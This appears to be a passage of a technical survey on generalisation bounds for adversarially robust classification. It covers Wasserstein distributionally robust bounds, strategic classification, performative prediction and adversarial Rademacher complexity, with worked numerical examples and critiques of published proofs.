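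*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) proves that d_L can also be smaller than the VC dimension of H. For example, if the adversary can replace any input with any other, every classifier that uses both labels has a worst-case loss of 1 on every example. These classifiers all share one loss function, and the two constant classifiers add only two more. Three functions cannot label two points in all four ways, so d_L is at most 1, however rich H is.

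We can therefore state a uniform convergence guarantee even though the perturbed distribution depends on h. The dependence can still make the guarantee hard to obtain, because the complexity that the perturbed distributions seemed to add is now part of the loss class.

### General learning and supervised learning

With P fixed and the map inside the loss, robust learning is an instance of Vapnik's general learning setting. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) defines this setting by a hypothesis class, a set of possible observations and a bounded function f(h; z) that scores hypothesis h on observation z. The learner sees independent observations from an unknown distribution and tries to minimise the expected score. The setting includes problems without labels, such as clustering, where z is a point, h is a set of k centres, and f(h;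 z) is the squared distance from z to the nearest centre.

Supervised learning is the special case in which f(h; (x, y)) = ℓ(h(x), y), so the score depends on h only through its prediction at x. The worst-case loss instead depends on h's predictions throughout U(x). Montasser and colleagues state that robust learning cannot in general be rewritten as supervised learning with a modified class or loss.

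The worst-case zero-one loss of a classifier h equals the ordinary zero-one loss of a function that assigns x the label + if h predicts + on all of U(x), the label − if h predicts − on all of it, and a third label, which always counts as wrong, if the predictions are mixed. But a supervised learner that does well on this rewritten problem has not necessarily found a robust classifier, because it may return any function of x, and most functions do not describe the robust behaviour of an actual classifier. For example, if a point z lies in both U(x) and U(x′), no classifier can be robustly + at x and robustly − at x′, because it would have to give z both labels.

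The distinction matters because in supervised classification a class is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds, and ERM is then enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this equivalence fails in general learning, where some problems are learnable even though ERM fails on them.

The supervised argument does not carry over to robust learning. When H can label a set of points in every possible way, any labeling could be the true one, so a learner cannot infer the remaining labels from those it has seen. Suppose instead that the worst-case losses take every pattern of zeros and ones on a set of positive examples. Then for every subset of the examples, some hypothesis is robust on exactly that subset. The labels are still easy to predict, since a classifier that answers + everywhere is right on all of them. A large d_L therefore rules out uniform convergence but not robust learning.

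### Other problems in which the test distribution moves

A fixed distribution shift is simpler in that the test distribution, though different from P, is the same for every hypothesis. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on scans from one machine and use it on scans from another. If the change is known, such as a fixed amount of blur, the hospital can apply it to the training scans and proceed as with the one-way thresholds. If it is unknown, the difficulty is a lack of data from the new distribution. Montasser obtains guarantees even for arbitrary test examples, but the learner must see unlabelled test examples in a batch and may decline to classify some of them.

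In strategic classification, the people being classified respond to the classifier. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, give each data point a number r, which measures how much it gains from the label +1, and a cost c(z; x) of changing x to z. Facing classifier h, the data point moves to the z that maximises

r · 1[h(z) = +1] − c(z; x),

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The training data are clean and true labels do not change, as in adversarial learning. If r = 1 for everyone, all applicants want to be accepted. If each data point instead prefers the opposite of its true label, the model reduces to the adversarial one.

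Strategic classification has the same complexity problem. Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic VC dimension for the labels that classifiers give after the data have moved, and in the adversarial case it equals the adversarial VC dimension. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that if each input can turn into at most k others, this dimension is at most of order d log k, up to smaller logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) adapts proofs by Montasser and colleagues to show that without such a limit, the VC dimension of the strategic losses can be arbitrarily larger than d.

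However, the inequality for data perturbed against another hypothesis fails because strategic movement can help a classifier. In the earlier example, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is + from 0.5 upwards. If everyone wants the label + and will move by up to 0.05, a bank that sets its cut-off at 0.55 makes no mistakes, because the true positives between 0.5 and 0.55 move up to the cut-off and the true negatives cannot reach it. If the applicants had responded to a cut-off of 0.5 instead, those positives would have stayed where they were and the 0.55 threshold would have had a risk of 0.05, so data that respond to another classifier overstate the risk here. Against an adversary, the same threshold has a risk of 0.1.

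Performative prediction covers any case in which deploying a model changes the data, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that it formally includes strategic classification. A distribution map sends each model θ to the distribution D(θ) that its deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the risk of θ on its own distribution into two parts, using a currently deployed model φ:

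R_{D(θ)}(θ) = R_{D(φ)}(θ) + [ R_{D(θ)}(θ) − R_{D(φ)}(θ) ].

The first term is small when θ performs well on the current data distribution. The bracket measures how much the risk changes because choosing θ shifts that distribution, and it can be negative, as it is for the bank. With worst-case perturbations, D(θ) is P_θ, and the bracket is never negative. It is then exactly the amount by which a test set perturbed against φ understates the adversarial risk of θ.

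Performative prediction therefore has two distinct goals. A model is performatively stable if it minimises risk on the distribution it produces, and performatively optimal if no other model has lower risk on the distribution that other model produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that in general neither property implies the other. They also treat adversarial attacks as a distribution map and suggest that adversarial robustness parallels stability.

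For worst-case perturbations the relation is tighter than that. If h is stable, then for every g in H

R_adv(h) = R_{P_h}(h) ≤ R_{P_h}(g) ≤ R_adv(g).

The first inequality follows from stability, and the second was proved above. Every stable hypothesis therefore has the lowest adversarial risk in H, but a hypothesis with the lowest adversarial risk need not be stable. If H contains only h₁ and h₂, both are optimal with an adversarial risk of 1, but neither is stable, because each has zero risk on the data perturbed against the other. Retraining on the latest perturbed data would alternate between them forever, with zero loss after every update.

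Convergence results for retraining don't remove this problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem whose conditions include that a small change in the model moves the distribution by a proportionally small Wasserstein distance. Worst points can violate this condition by jumping when the model barely changes. Under a max-norm limit of ε, changing the weights of a linear classifier from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) moves the second coordinate of every worst point by 2ε, and the jump is just as large if we replace 0.01 with a millionth. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* allows discontinuous distribution maps but assumes a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

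The learner also has different information in the two problems. In performative prediction, the learner usually sees data from D(θ) only after deploying θ. In adversarially robust learning, the learner knows U and can, at least in principle, compute the worst-case loss of every hypothesis on the same clean sample without deploying any of them. The perturbed distribution's dependence on the hypothesis can therefore be moved into the loss.

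Distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case risk over a given set of distributions, is closer still. The set is fixed, but the worst distribution in it may depend on the hypothesis. Adversarial risk equals the worst-case risk over the W∞ ball of the previous section, so the worst-case risk over any set containing this ball is an upper bound on the adversarial risk of every hypothesis.

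## Bounds from the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball

Every perturbed distribution P_h lies within ε of P, whichever hypothesis h produced it. Instead of tracking P_h, we can therefore bound the risk of h on every distribution in the ball at once. Tu and colleagues do this with a W1 ball. For a hypothesis h, let

V_ε(P, h) = sup over Q with W1(P, Q) ≤ ε of R_Q(h)

be its worst risk over the ball. Since P_h is in the ball, R_adv(h) ≤ V_ε(P, h). A W∞ ball would give equality, but W1 balls already had a generalisation theory, developed for test data that drift away from the training distribution.

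### The dual formula

V_ε(P, h) is a supremum over infinitely many distributions. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, turn it into a minimum over a single number. Write z for an example (x, y) and f(z) for the loss of h on it. If f is upper semicontinuous, then

V_ε(P, h) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P φ_λ(z) },

where φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of { f(z′) − λ d(z, z′) }.

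We can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance. Then φ_λ(z) is the highest value of the loss minus the total penalty that an adversary can reach by moving z.

The proof first shows that the right-hand side of the formula is an upper bound for every λ ≥ 0. Any Q in the ball has a coupling with P whose pairs (Z, Z′) are at most ε apart on average. By the definition of φ_λ, f(Z′) ≤ φ_λ(Z) + λ d(Z, Z′), and averaging gives R_Q(h) ≤ E_P φ_λ + λε. To show that the bound is tight, Gao and Kleywegt use the conditions for a minimum over λ to construct distributions in the ball whose risk comes arbitrarily close to it. Their formula holds for Wasserstein distances of any finite order p, with ε^p and d^p in place of ε and d, and for any distribution P, including a training sample. If the ball is centred on a sample and contains a worst distribution, then some worst distribution moves each training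 example to a single point, except for at most one example, whose probability it splits between two points.

This freedom to split can raise the worst risk in the ball above the adversarial risk. Suppose every example has x = 2 and label +, h answers + when x is above 0, and ε = 1. No move of at most 1 makes h wrong, so its adversarial risk is 0. The W1 ball limits only the average distance, so an adversary can move half of the probability from 2 to 0, where h is wrong, and leave the rest in place. The worst risk with labels fixed is therefore 0.5. The dual formula gives the same value, since φ_λ equals max(0, 1 − 2λ) at every example and λ + max(0, 1 − 2λ) has its minimum of 0.5 at λ = 0.5.

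The metric that Tu and colleagues use for classification makes the result worse. It adds 1 to the distance between two examples when their labels differ, so the adversary can relabel all the data by moving it an average distance of exactly 1. The worst risk is then 1, the highest possible value, even for a classifier that no permitted perturbation can fool. Adding an infinite distance instead would bring the worst risk back to 0.5, but their theorem requires the space of examples to have a finite diameter. The added distance can therefore be large but not infinite, and the diameter in the bound grows with it.

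More data cannot reduce V_ε(P, h), because it depends on P and not on the sample. If all the data lie at a distance r > ε from the decision boundary, the adversarial risk is 0, but the worst risk over a W1 ball of radius ε is ε/r, even with labels fixed. When r = 100ε, this is still 1%. For a ball of order p, the worst risk is (ε/r)^p, so higher orders give tighter bounds. P_h lies in all of these balls, and Tu and colleagues choose p = 1 for ease of exposition.

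### From the true distribution to the sample

Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each training example probability 1/n. The learner can in principle calculate the worst risk around P̂, but not around P. *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) studies the learner that picks the hypothesis with the smallest V_ε(P̂, h).

The dual formula makes the comparison between P̂ and P manageable. Let λ̂ be the price that attains the minimum for P̂. It is also one of the candidates in the minimum for P, so the terms λ̂ε cancel and

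V_ε(P, h) − V_ε(P̂, h) ≤ E_P φ_λ̂ − E_P̂ φ_λ̂.

The right-hand side is an ordinary generalisation gap. P is fixed and the training examples are independent draws from it, so we only need uniform convergence for the functions φ_λ, one for each hypothesis and each value of λ. This class is little larger than the original loss class. If two losses differ by at most t everywhere, their φ_λ also differ by at most t for the same λ, and changing λ by s changes φ_λ by at most s times the diameter Δ of the space of examples. A cover of the losses and a grid of λ values together give a cover of the new class.

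The grid has to be finite, so the argument needs a limit on λ̂. Suppose every loss is L-Lipschitz. At a price of L no move is worth its cost, and higher prices only increase λε, so λ̂ ≤ L. Lee and Raginsky deduce that the chosen hypothesis ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V_ε(P, ĥ) − min over h of V_ε(P, h) ≤ 48 I/√n + 48 LΔ/√n + 3M √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Here M is the largest possible loss and I is the entropy integral ∫ √(ln N(r)) dr. In the covering number N(r), the distance between two loss functions is their largest difference at any point of the space. A distance based only on typical data would leave out differences at points that P never produces but an adversary can reach.

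For a ball of order p, the term 48 LΔ/√n becomes 48 LΔ^p / (√n ε^(p−1)). Raising the order can lower the worst risk, but it can also increase this term. If the diameter is 20 times ε, going from p = 1 to p = 2 multiplies the term by 20, while in the example with all data at x = 2 it lowers the worst risk only from 0.5 to 0.25.

### A bound from clean training loss

Tu and colleagues apply the same argument to adversarial risk, with a weaker condition than a common Lipschitz constant. They also rewrite the worst risk around the sample. If we subtract the clean training loss R̂(h) from the dual formula, what remains is

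min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + average over the sample of (φ_λ(z) − f(z)) }.

Let λ⁺ be the smallest price at which the average is zero, so that no training example is worth moving. Setting λ = λ⁺ shows that V_ε(P̂, h) ≤ R̂(h) + λ⁺ε. Their Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_adv(h) ≤ R̂(h) + λ⁺ε + 24 J/√n + 12√π ΛΔ/√n + M √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

J is the entropy integral with N(r/2) in place of N(r), and Λ is the width of the range of possible values for the optimal dual multiplier λ̂. Corollary 1 applies the theorem to support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. The last column of the table gives the size of each term when inputs and weights have Euclidean norm at most 1, D = 784, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01. The dimension and sample size are those of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

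| Term | What it measures | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R̂(h) | Loss on the unperturbed training examples | Depends on h |
| λ⁺ε | How steeply the loss can rise from a training example, times the adversary's reach | At most 2ε |
| 24 J/√n | Complexity of the loss class | About 16.5 |
| 12√π ΛΔ/√n | Cost of searching over prices | About 0.52 |
| M √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) | Chance of an unrepresentative sample | About 0.012 |

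The hinge loss cannot exceed 2 in this example, so a bound above 16 gives no information. The complexity term is 144√(D/n), which falls below 2 only at about 4 million training examples and reaches 0.1 at about 1.6 billion. The corresponding term for neural networks is larger. For a two-layer ReLU network on the same data, with every weight matrix having spectral and Frobenius norm 1 and the margin parameter of the loss set to 1, the term is at least 3,600, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

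The theorem uses the clean training loss, so it does not compare adversarial risk with empirical adversarial risk and cannot explain why a network that withstands attacks on its training images fails on test images. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tu and colleagues noted that the first two terms did not seem to be the same as the empirical adversarial risk. Their sum is never smaller than the empirical adversarial risk, because that risk is at most V_ε(P̂, h), but it can be much larger. In the example with all data at x = 2, the empirical adversarial risk is 0 and the first two terms add up to 1.

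For linear classifiers, the penalty λ⁺ε can also increase when an example is classified correctly by a wider margin, even though the wider margin makes the example harder to attack. Relabelling is again the cause. If a training example has margin m between 0 and 1, changing its label moves it a distance of 1 and raises its hinge loss from 1 − m to 1 + m, so λ⁺ is at least 2m.

A more direct argument gives a far better bound for this class. A perturbation of length at most ε lowers the margin by at most ε‖w‖, so it raises the hinge loss by at most that much, and R_adv(h) ≤ R(h) + ε‖w‖. The ordinary Rademacher bound shows that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by at most about 0.02 for every h at once. Together, these bound R_adv(h) by the clean training loss R̂(h) plus the penalty ε‖w‖ plus about 0.02. The earlier bound has the same form, but with 17 in place of 0.02. Most of the 17 therefore comes from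 the covering numbers and would be there even with ε = 0, when there is no adversary.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose, both because they consider the worst distribution in the ball to avoid computing the transport map and because they use covering numbers where Rademacher complexity might be tighter. In an earlier version, they say the result has "an unavoidable dimension dependency", which they hope Rademacher complexity would remove. They also expect that deriving the transport map directly could give better bounds for some simple problems. Linear classifiers are one such problem, since their map has the explicit formula given earlier.

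### Whether the extra term vanishes

Tu and colleagues state that the term containing Λ in their theorem vanishes at ε = 0, which would leave the usual bound for learning without an adversary. They present this as an advantage over Lee and Raginsky, whose term, they say, keeps the constant L however small ε is.

The published proof does not establish this for small positive ε. For one hypothesis and one sample, the optimal multiplier λ̂ lies between λ⁺ and a lower limit λ⁻, and Tu and colleagues prove that λ⁻ approaches λ⁺ as ε goes to 0. But Λ is the width of a range that covers these intervals for all hypotheses and samples, and different intervals shrink to different points.

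For the linear classifiers above, the range need not shrink as ε does. If w has norm 1 and the sample contains the input x = w with label +, that example has margin 1 and λ⁺ = 2. If w is close to zero, the loss hardly varies and λ⁺ is close to 0. The range therefore runs from 0 to 2, so Λ = 2 for every ε between 0 and 1, and the term stays at 0.52 however weak the adversary is.

The theorem is still valid, but its bound does not approach the ordinary one as ε goes to 0. At ε = 0 the ball contains only P, so the ordinary bound applies without a search over the dual variable. The bound from the direct argument for linear classifiers has no such jump, since its penalty ε‖w‖ goes to 0 with ε.

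Tu and colleagues also note that Λ is at most M/ε, so the extra term is smaller when the adversary is very strong. In the linear example, this matters only when ε exceeds 1, which lets the adversary move any input past the origin.

### Charging for distance instead of limiting it

The dual formula has a practical use even if we never minimise over λ. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price in advance and train the network to minimise the average of

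φ_λ(x, y) = sup over x′ of { ℓ(h(x′), y) − λ‖x′ − x‖² }.

The label stays fixed because they give label changes an infinite cost. Any point x′ within ε of x incurs a charge of at most λε², so the worst-case loss at (x, y) is at most φ_λ(x, y) + λε². Averaging over P gives

R_adv(h) ≤ λε² + E_P φ_λ.

With λ fixed, each hypothesis has one function φ_λ, so a standard uniform convergence argument bounds E_P φ_λ by its training average plus an error term. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a certificate computable after training, an upper bound on the worst risk over a Wasserstein ball. Apart from the statistical error, the certificate is tight when the ball's radius equals the transport cost that the adversary incurs on the training set.

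The certificate fits adversarial training better than a bound based on clean loss, because φ_λ uses the network's loss at perturbed training inputs. But it requires the true maximum over x′. If the search stops at a lower local maximum, the computed average is too small and no longer guarantees an upper bound.

For smooth losses, the earlier condition 2λ > L solves this problem, because gradient ascent then converges quickly to the only maximum. L is again the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Sinha and colleagues' training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods of the time. They also prove that finding worst perturbations is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and recommend smooth activations. On realistic networks, a λ large enough to meet the condition keeps the perturbations very small, and Sinha and colleagues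 claim only "small to moderate" robustness.

The large penalty λ also makes the perturbed distribution change smoothly with the hypothesis. Sinha and colleagues show that the distance between two networks' worst points is at most K/(2λ − L) times the distance between their weights, where K bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights. With a hard limit on each coordinate, the worst points of a linear classifier jumped by 2ε when a weight went from 0.01 to −0.01. With a squared-distance penalty and the unclipped linear loss 1 − y⟨w, x⟩, the worst point is x − yw/(2λ), so the same change moves it by only 0.01/λ.

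### Guarantees that depend less on dimension

We can also centre the ball on the training sample and make it large enough to contain P. The worst risk over this ball is at least R(h) for every h, so the bound needs no complexity term. But the ball may have to be very large. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) explain in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* that the standard results require a radius of order n^(−1/D). With D = 784 and n = 60,000, n^(−1/D) is 0.986, and halving it would take 2^784 (about 10^236) times as much data.

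The ball does not need to contain P, as long as it contains, for each hypothesis, some distribution on which that hypothesis does at least as badly as on P. A radius of order 1/√n can be enough for that. Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) avoids the exponential dependence on dimension but, as Azizian and colleagues note, leaves error terms that vanish only as the radius shrinks to zero. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) obtains bounds for Wasserstein balls of any type and for measures of risk other than the expected loss.

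Azizian and colleagues remove the error terms for W2 balls and twice-differentiable losses. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend this to continuous losses, including the hinge loss and networks with ReLU activations, and to data that mix numbers and categories. For a W1 ball, their proof shows that with high probability every h satisfies

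R_adv(h) ≤ V_ε(P, h) ≤ V_{ε + a/√n}(P̂, h),

where a depends on the loss class but not on n. To guard against an adversary of strength ε, the learner therefore trains against a ball of slightly larger radius. Le and Malick also prove a bound in the other direction, V_ε(P̂, h) ≤ V_{ε + a/√n}(P, h), so the training value cannot be much too pessimistic about the worst risk over the ball. Together these are true generalisation results, since both sides measure performance under attack.

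The results hold only for radii well below a critical radius. Each hypothesis has an average transport cost for moving every example to a point where its loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these costs over all hypotheses. Beyond this radius, the worst-case risk of some hypothesis no longer depends on the data. If a hypothesis has the same loss everywhere, such as a linear classifier with w = 0 or a network whose last layer is all zeros, the critical radius is zero and the guarantee does not apply. The class must therefore exclude such hypotheses and cannot contain others arbitrarily close to them.

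The constants are also large. For a class with p bounded parameters, a grows at least in proportion to √p, so the guarantee depends on the size of the network, though not exponentially on the input dimension. Le and Malick give explicit estimates for logistic regression with squared distance as the cost. If the data lie in a ball of diameter 1 and all weight vectors have length 1, these estimates guarantee the result only with more than 100 billion training examples, assuming the critical radius is no larger than their lower bound for it.

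Better statistical rates also don't change the shape of the ball. If all the data is at x = 2, a classifier with zero adversarial risk still has a worst-case risk of at least 0.5 over the W1 ball. Le and Malick's theorem doesn't apply to the W∞ ball, because it requires a cost that varies continuously with distance, and the W∞ ball's hard limit on how far points can move corresponds to a cost that jumps from zero to infinity at ε.

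### Learning the transport map

Tu and colleagues took the worst case over the ball because they could not compute the transport map. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a model to approximate such a map. They update a classifier and a map together, the classifier to lower the loss on the moved data and the map to raise that loss minus a penalty for squared distance. They also train a neural network to imitate the moves made on the training examples, so that it can perturb new inputs without a new search.

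Their theorems bound the number of updates needed to come close to a stationary point, where small changes to the classifier or the map bring almost no improvement. The theory uses only averages over the true distribution and, in their words, "does not address the finite sample effect". In their experiments the learned map generalises to test inputs, which is evidence about the attack but does not bound the classifier's adversarial risk on new data.

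Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues get closer to ordinary adversarial training. Under a squared-distance penalty, the best map produces its perturbed distribution by moving the data the least average squared distance. They therefore search only maps with this property, by writing the map as the gradient of a convex neural network. They prove that if the loss is convex in the weights, H steps of training come within a term of order 1/√H of the best penalised risk, plus the average amount by which the attacks fell short of the best ones. This too is an optimisation result, and the risk in it is usually the one on the training sample. Another of their theorems involves random sampling, but it shows that a large enough batch lets a multi-start attack find near-optimal perturbations, not that robustness on the sample carries over to new data.

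The experiments are still encouraging. On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbations of length up to 0.5, a network trained with the convex map classified 57.7% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 50.3% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set, its accuracy without an attack was 82.6%, compared with 80.3%. These are test accuracies, so the gain could have come from a smaller generalisation gap or from a better fit to the perturbed training images.

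To certify robustness using a learned map, we would need an upper bound on the adversarial risk. This would require both a generalisation bound for the map and a bound on how far it falls short of the best map on new inputs.

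## Bounds from the complexity of the worst-case loss class

A Wasserstein ball contains every perturbed distribution, but also many distributions that no adversary can produce. The alternative is to keep P fixed and measure the complexity of the worst-case losses L_h themselves. Khim and Loh took this route in 2018, at the same time as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard Rademacher bound applies to the worst-case loss class as it does to any other class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

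R_adv(h) ≤ R̂_adv(h) + 2 Rad_adv(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Rad_adv(H) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity of H, which is the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case loss class:

Rad_adv(H) = E sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ L_h(xᵢ, yᵢ).

This theorem bounds the adversarial risk using the empirical adversarial risk, which adversarial training is designed to lower, whereas the theorem of Tu and colleagues uses the clean training loss. The hard part is bounding Rad_adv(H), because each L_h contains a maximum over U(x).

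### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers the maximum has an explicit solution. Suppose the loss is φ(y⟨w, x⟩), where φ never rises as the margin grows and is L-Lipschitz. One example is the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins up to 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of γ, so that L = 1/γ. The worst perturbation, derived earlier, lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ under a max-norm limit, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

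φ( y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ ).

The quantity inside φ is the reduced margin. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying φ multiplies Rademacher complexity by at most L, so it is enough to bound the complexity of the reduced margins. Let H contain all w of Euclidean length at most W, and write u = (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = (1/n) Σ σᵢ. The complexity is then

E sup over w of { ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁ }.

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The term ⟨w, u⟩ gives the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the linear functions, Rad. In the other term, ‖w‖₁ can take any value from 0 to W√D. If v is positive, the supremum is 0, at w = 0. If v is negative, it is ε|v|W√D. The expected size of v is at most 1/√n, and half of that comes from negative values, so the complexity of the reduced margins is at most

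Rad + εW√D / (2√n).

Yin and colleagues prove this without the factor ½. That factor comes from *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020).

Awasthi and colleagues also prove the lower bound by symmetry. Flipping every random sign leaves the expectation unchanged, and so does replacing w by −w. The complexity therefore also equals the expected supremum of ⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁. The sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum, so averaging this expression with the original one cancels the ε term and leaves at least Rad. Averaging a different pair of equivalent expressions cancels ⟨w, u⟩ instead and leaves at least εW√D / (2√(2n)). The upper bound is therefore at most about 2.4 times the larger of these two lower bounds.

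Yin and colleagues state the same result with an unspecified constant, but their proof of the lower bound contains a slip. They note that the best w has the same signs as u, use this to simplify the expression, and then take the supremum over all w, including those whose signs differ from u's. This can overstate the supremum when v is large. Awasthi and colleagues' argument does not rely on this step, so the theorem still holds.

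For CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, D = 3,072, n = 50,000 and W = 1, εW√D/√n is about 0.0078. Rademacher complexity enters the risk bound with a factor of 2, which cancels the ½, so the adversary adds about 0.0078 to the bound on the generalisation gap when φ is 1-Lipschitz. If we limit ‖w‖₁ to 1 instead of the Euclidean norm, the factor √D disappears and the adversary adds only 0.00014.

Neither number is large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image can have a Euclidean length of up to √3072, or about 55, so the ordinary part of the bound can be as large as 0.5. The factor √D dominates only when the length of the data does not grow with the dimension. Limiting the sum of absolute weights also leaves a smaller class, which may fit the data less well.

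Yin and colleagues tested both effects on multi-class linear classifiers, each trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. A stronger penalty on the absolute weights reduced the adversarial generalisation gap. They also resized the digits to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's Euclidean length the same, and the gap grew with the number of pixels. Dimension explains less of this growth than it seems to, because ε stayed the same while the pixel values shrank. To keep the length fixed, they replaced each pixel with four pixels of half its value. For a linear classifier with equal weights within each group of four, this is equivalent to doubling ε on the original images.

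Awasthi and colleagues extend the bounds to other norms. The a-norm of a vector is (Σ|xᵢ|^a)^(1/a), which is the sum of absolute values for a = 1, the Euclidean length for a = 2 and the largest absolute coordinate for a = ∞. If the perturbation is bounded in a-norm and the weights in b-norm, the factor √D becomes D^(1 − 1/a − 1/b), or 1 if that is larger. For D = 3,072, the factor is as follows:

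| Limit on the perturbation | Limit on the sum of absolute weights | Limit on the Euclidean length of w | Limit on the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor is 1 exactly when 1/a + 1/b ≥ 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore suggest regularising the weights with the dual of the norm that limits the adversary.

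### Why the proof does not extend to networks

Networks have no formula for the worst-case input, and a formula alone would not be enough to extend the usual proofs for deep networks. Those proofs proceed one layer at a time, treating the earlier layers' outputs on the training sample as fixed inputs to the next layer. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that this fails with an adversary because the worst input for the first few layers is generally not the worst input for the whole network. Adding a layer therefore changes the inputs to all the layers before it.

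For networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity for any Lipschitz activation that is zero at zero. For fixed norms, their bound grows with √(Dm), where m is the number of hidden neurons. For ReLU networks, they also give a version that replaces √(Dm) with counts of the possible on/off patterns of the neurons at the worst-case points. They bound these counts by m raised to a power of order 1/ε², but only under further assumptions, and this bound is of little use when ε is small.

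Some dependence on D is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues consider ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most s, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. When perturbations are limited in max norm, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least a constant times sε√(D/n), for any depth.

### Bounding a different loss

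Another way to avoid the maximum is to replace the worst-case loss with a larger loss that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh do this with a function transformation that turns the network into a tree, in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the input, and lets the adversary perturb each copy separately. They can then move the maximum inside the network and apply it to one linear function at a time.

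The extra freedom can make the new loss far too pessimistic. Let f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), and suppose the input x = 1 has label + and ε = 0.5. The function equals 1 everywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the adversary cannot reduce the margin. If it may perturb the input to each neuron separately, it can move the input to 0.5 for the first neuron and 1.5 for the second, which reduces the margin from 1 to 0.

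Khim and Loh's method originally covered only two classes. Tu and colleagues note that a later version handles more classes but multiplies the bound by the number of classes. Yin and colleagues use a different upper bound on the loss, for networks with one hidden layer and max-norm perturbations. They derive it from a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the maximisation over perturbations with an easier one over matrices, where the maximum is at least as high. If the sum of the absolute weights in the hidden layer is bounded, the resulting risk bound has no explicit factor of D and grows only logarithmically with the width.

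Xiao and colleagues correctly object that such results do not bound the robust generalisation gap. But both surrogates are at least as large as the worst-case loss, so a bound on the surrogate risk also bounds R_adv(h). This bound is useful if the surrogate loss on the training set is small, which it may not be for networks trained against ordinary attacks. The objection is more serious for Gao and Wang's surrogate, the loss after a single gradient step (FGSM). One step may miss the worst point, so this surrogate can be smaller than the worst-case loss, and a bound on it gives no guarantee against a stronger attack.

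### Covers that survive the maximum

For functions with continuous values there is a more direct route, and it rests on a short inequality. For any two bounded functions f and g on U(x),

| sup f − sup g | ≤ sup | f − g |,

where every supremum is over U(x). To prove it, call the right-hand side Δ. At every point z of U(x), f(z) ≤ g(z) + Δ ≤ sup g + Δ, and therefore sup f ≤ sup g + Δ. Swapping f and g gives the other direction.

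Xiao and colleagues use a version with a single point. If f has the higher maximum and reaches it at z, then sup f − sup g ≤ f(z) − g(z), because g(z) cannot exceed sup g. They call z an intermediate adversarial example, and use it to compare the two functions at the same input even though each has its own worst point.

Now take a cover of the ordinary losses in the uniform norm, which measures the largest difference between two functions at any input. If two losses differ by at most r everywhere, their worst-case versions also differ by at most r everywhere. The same representatives therefore cover the worst-case loss class at the same scale, and with N(r) the covering number of the ordinary losses, the bound from the first section carries over:

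| R_adv(h) − R̂_adv(h) | ≤ 2r + √( (ln 2N(r) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If two hypotheses have similar losses on every input the adversary can reach, they have similar risks on every distribution over those inputs, including each other's perturbed distributions. The dependence of P_h on h therefore causes no problem here. The adversary's strength does not appear in the bound, provided that closeness between losses is measured over all the inputs the adversary can reach.

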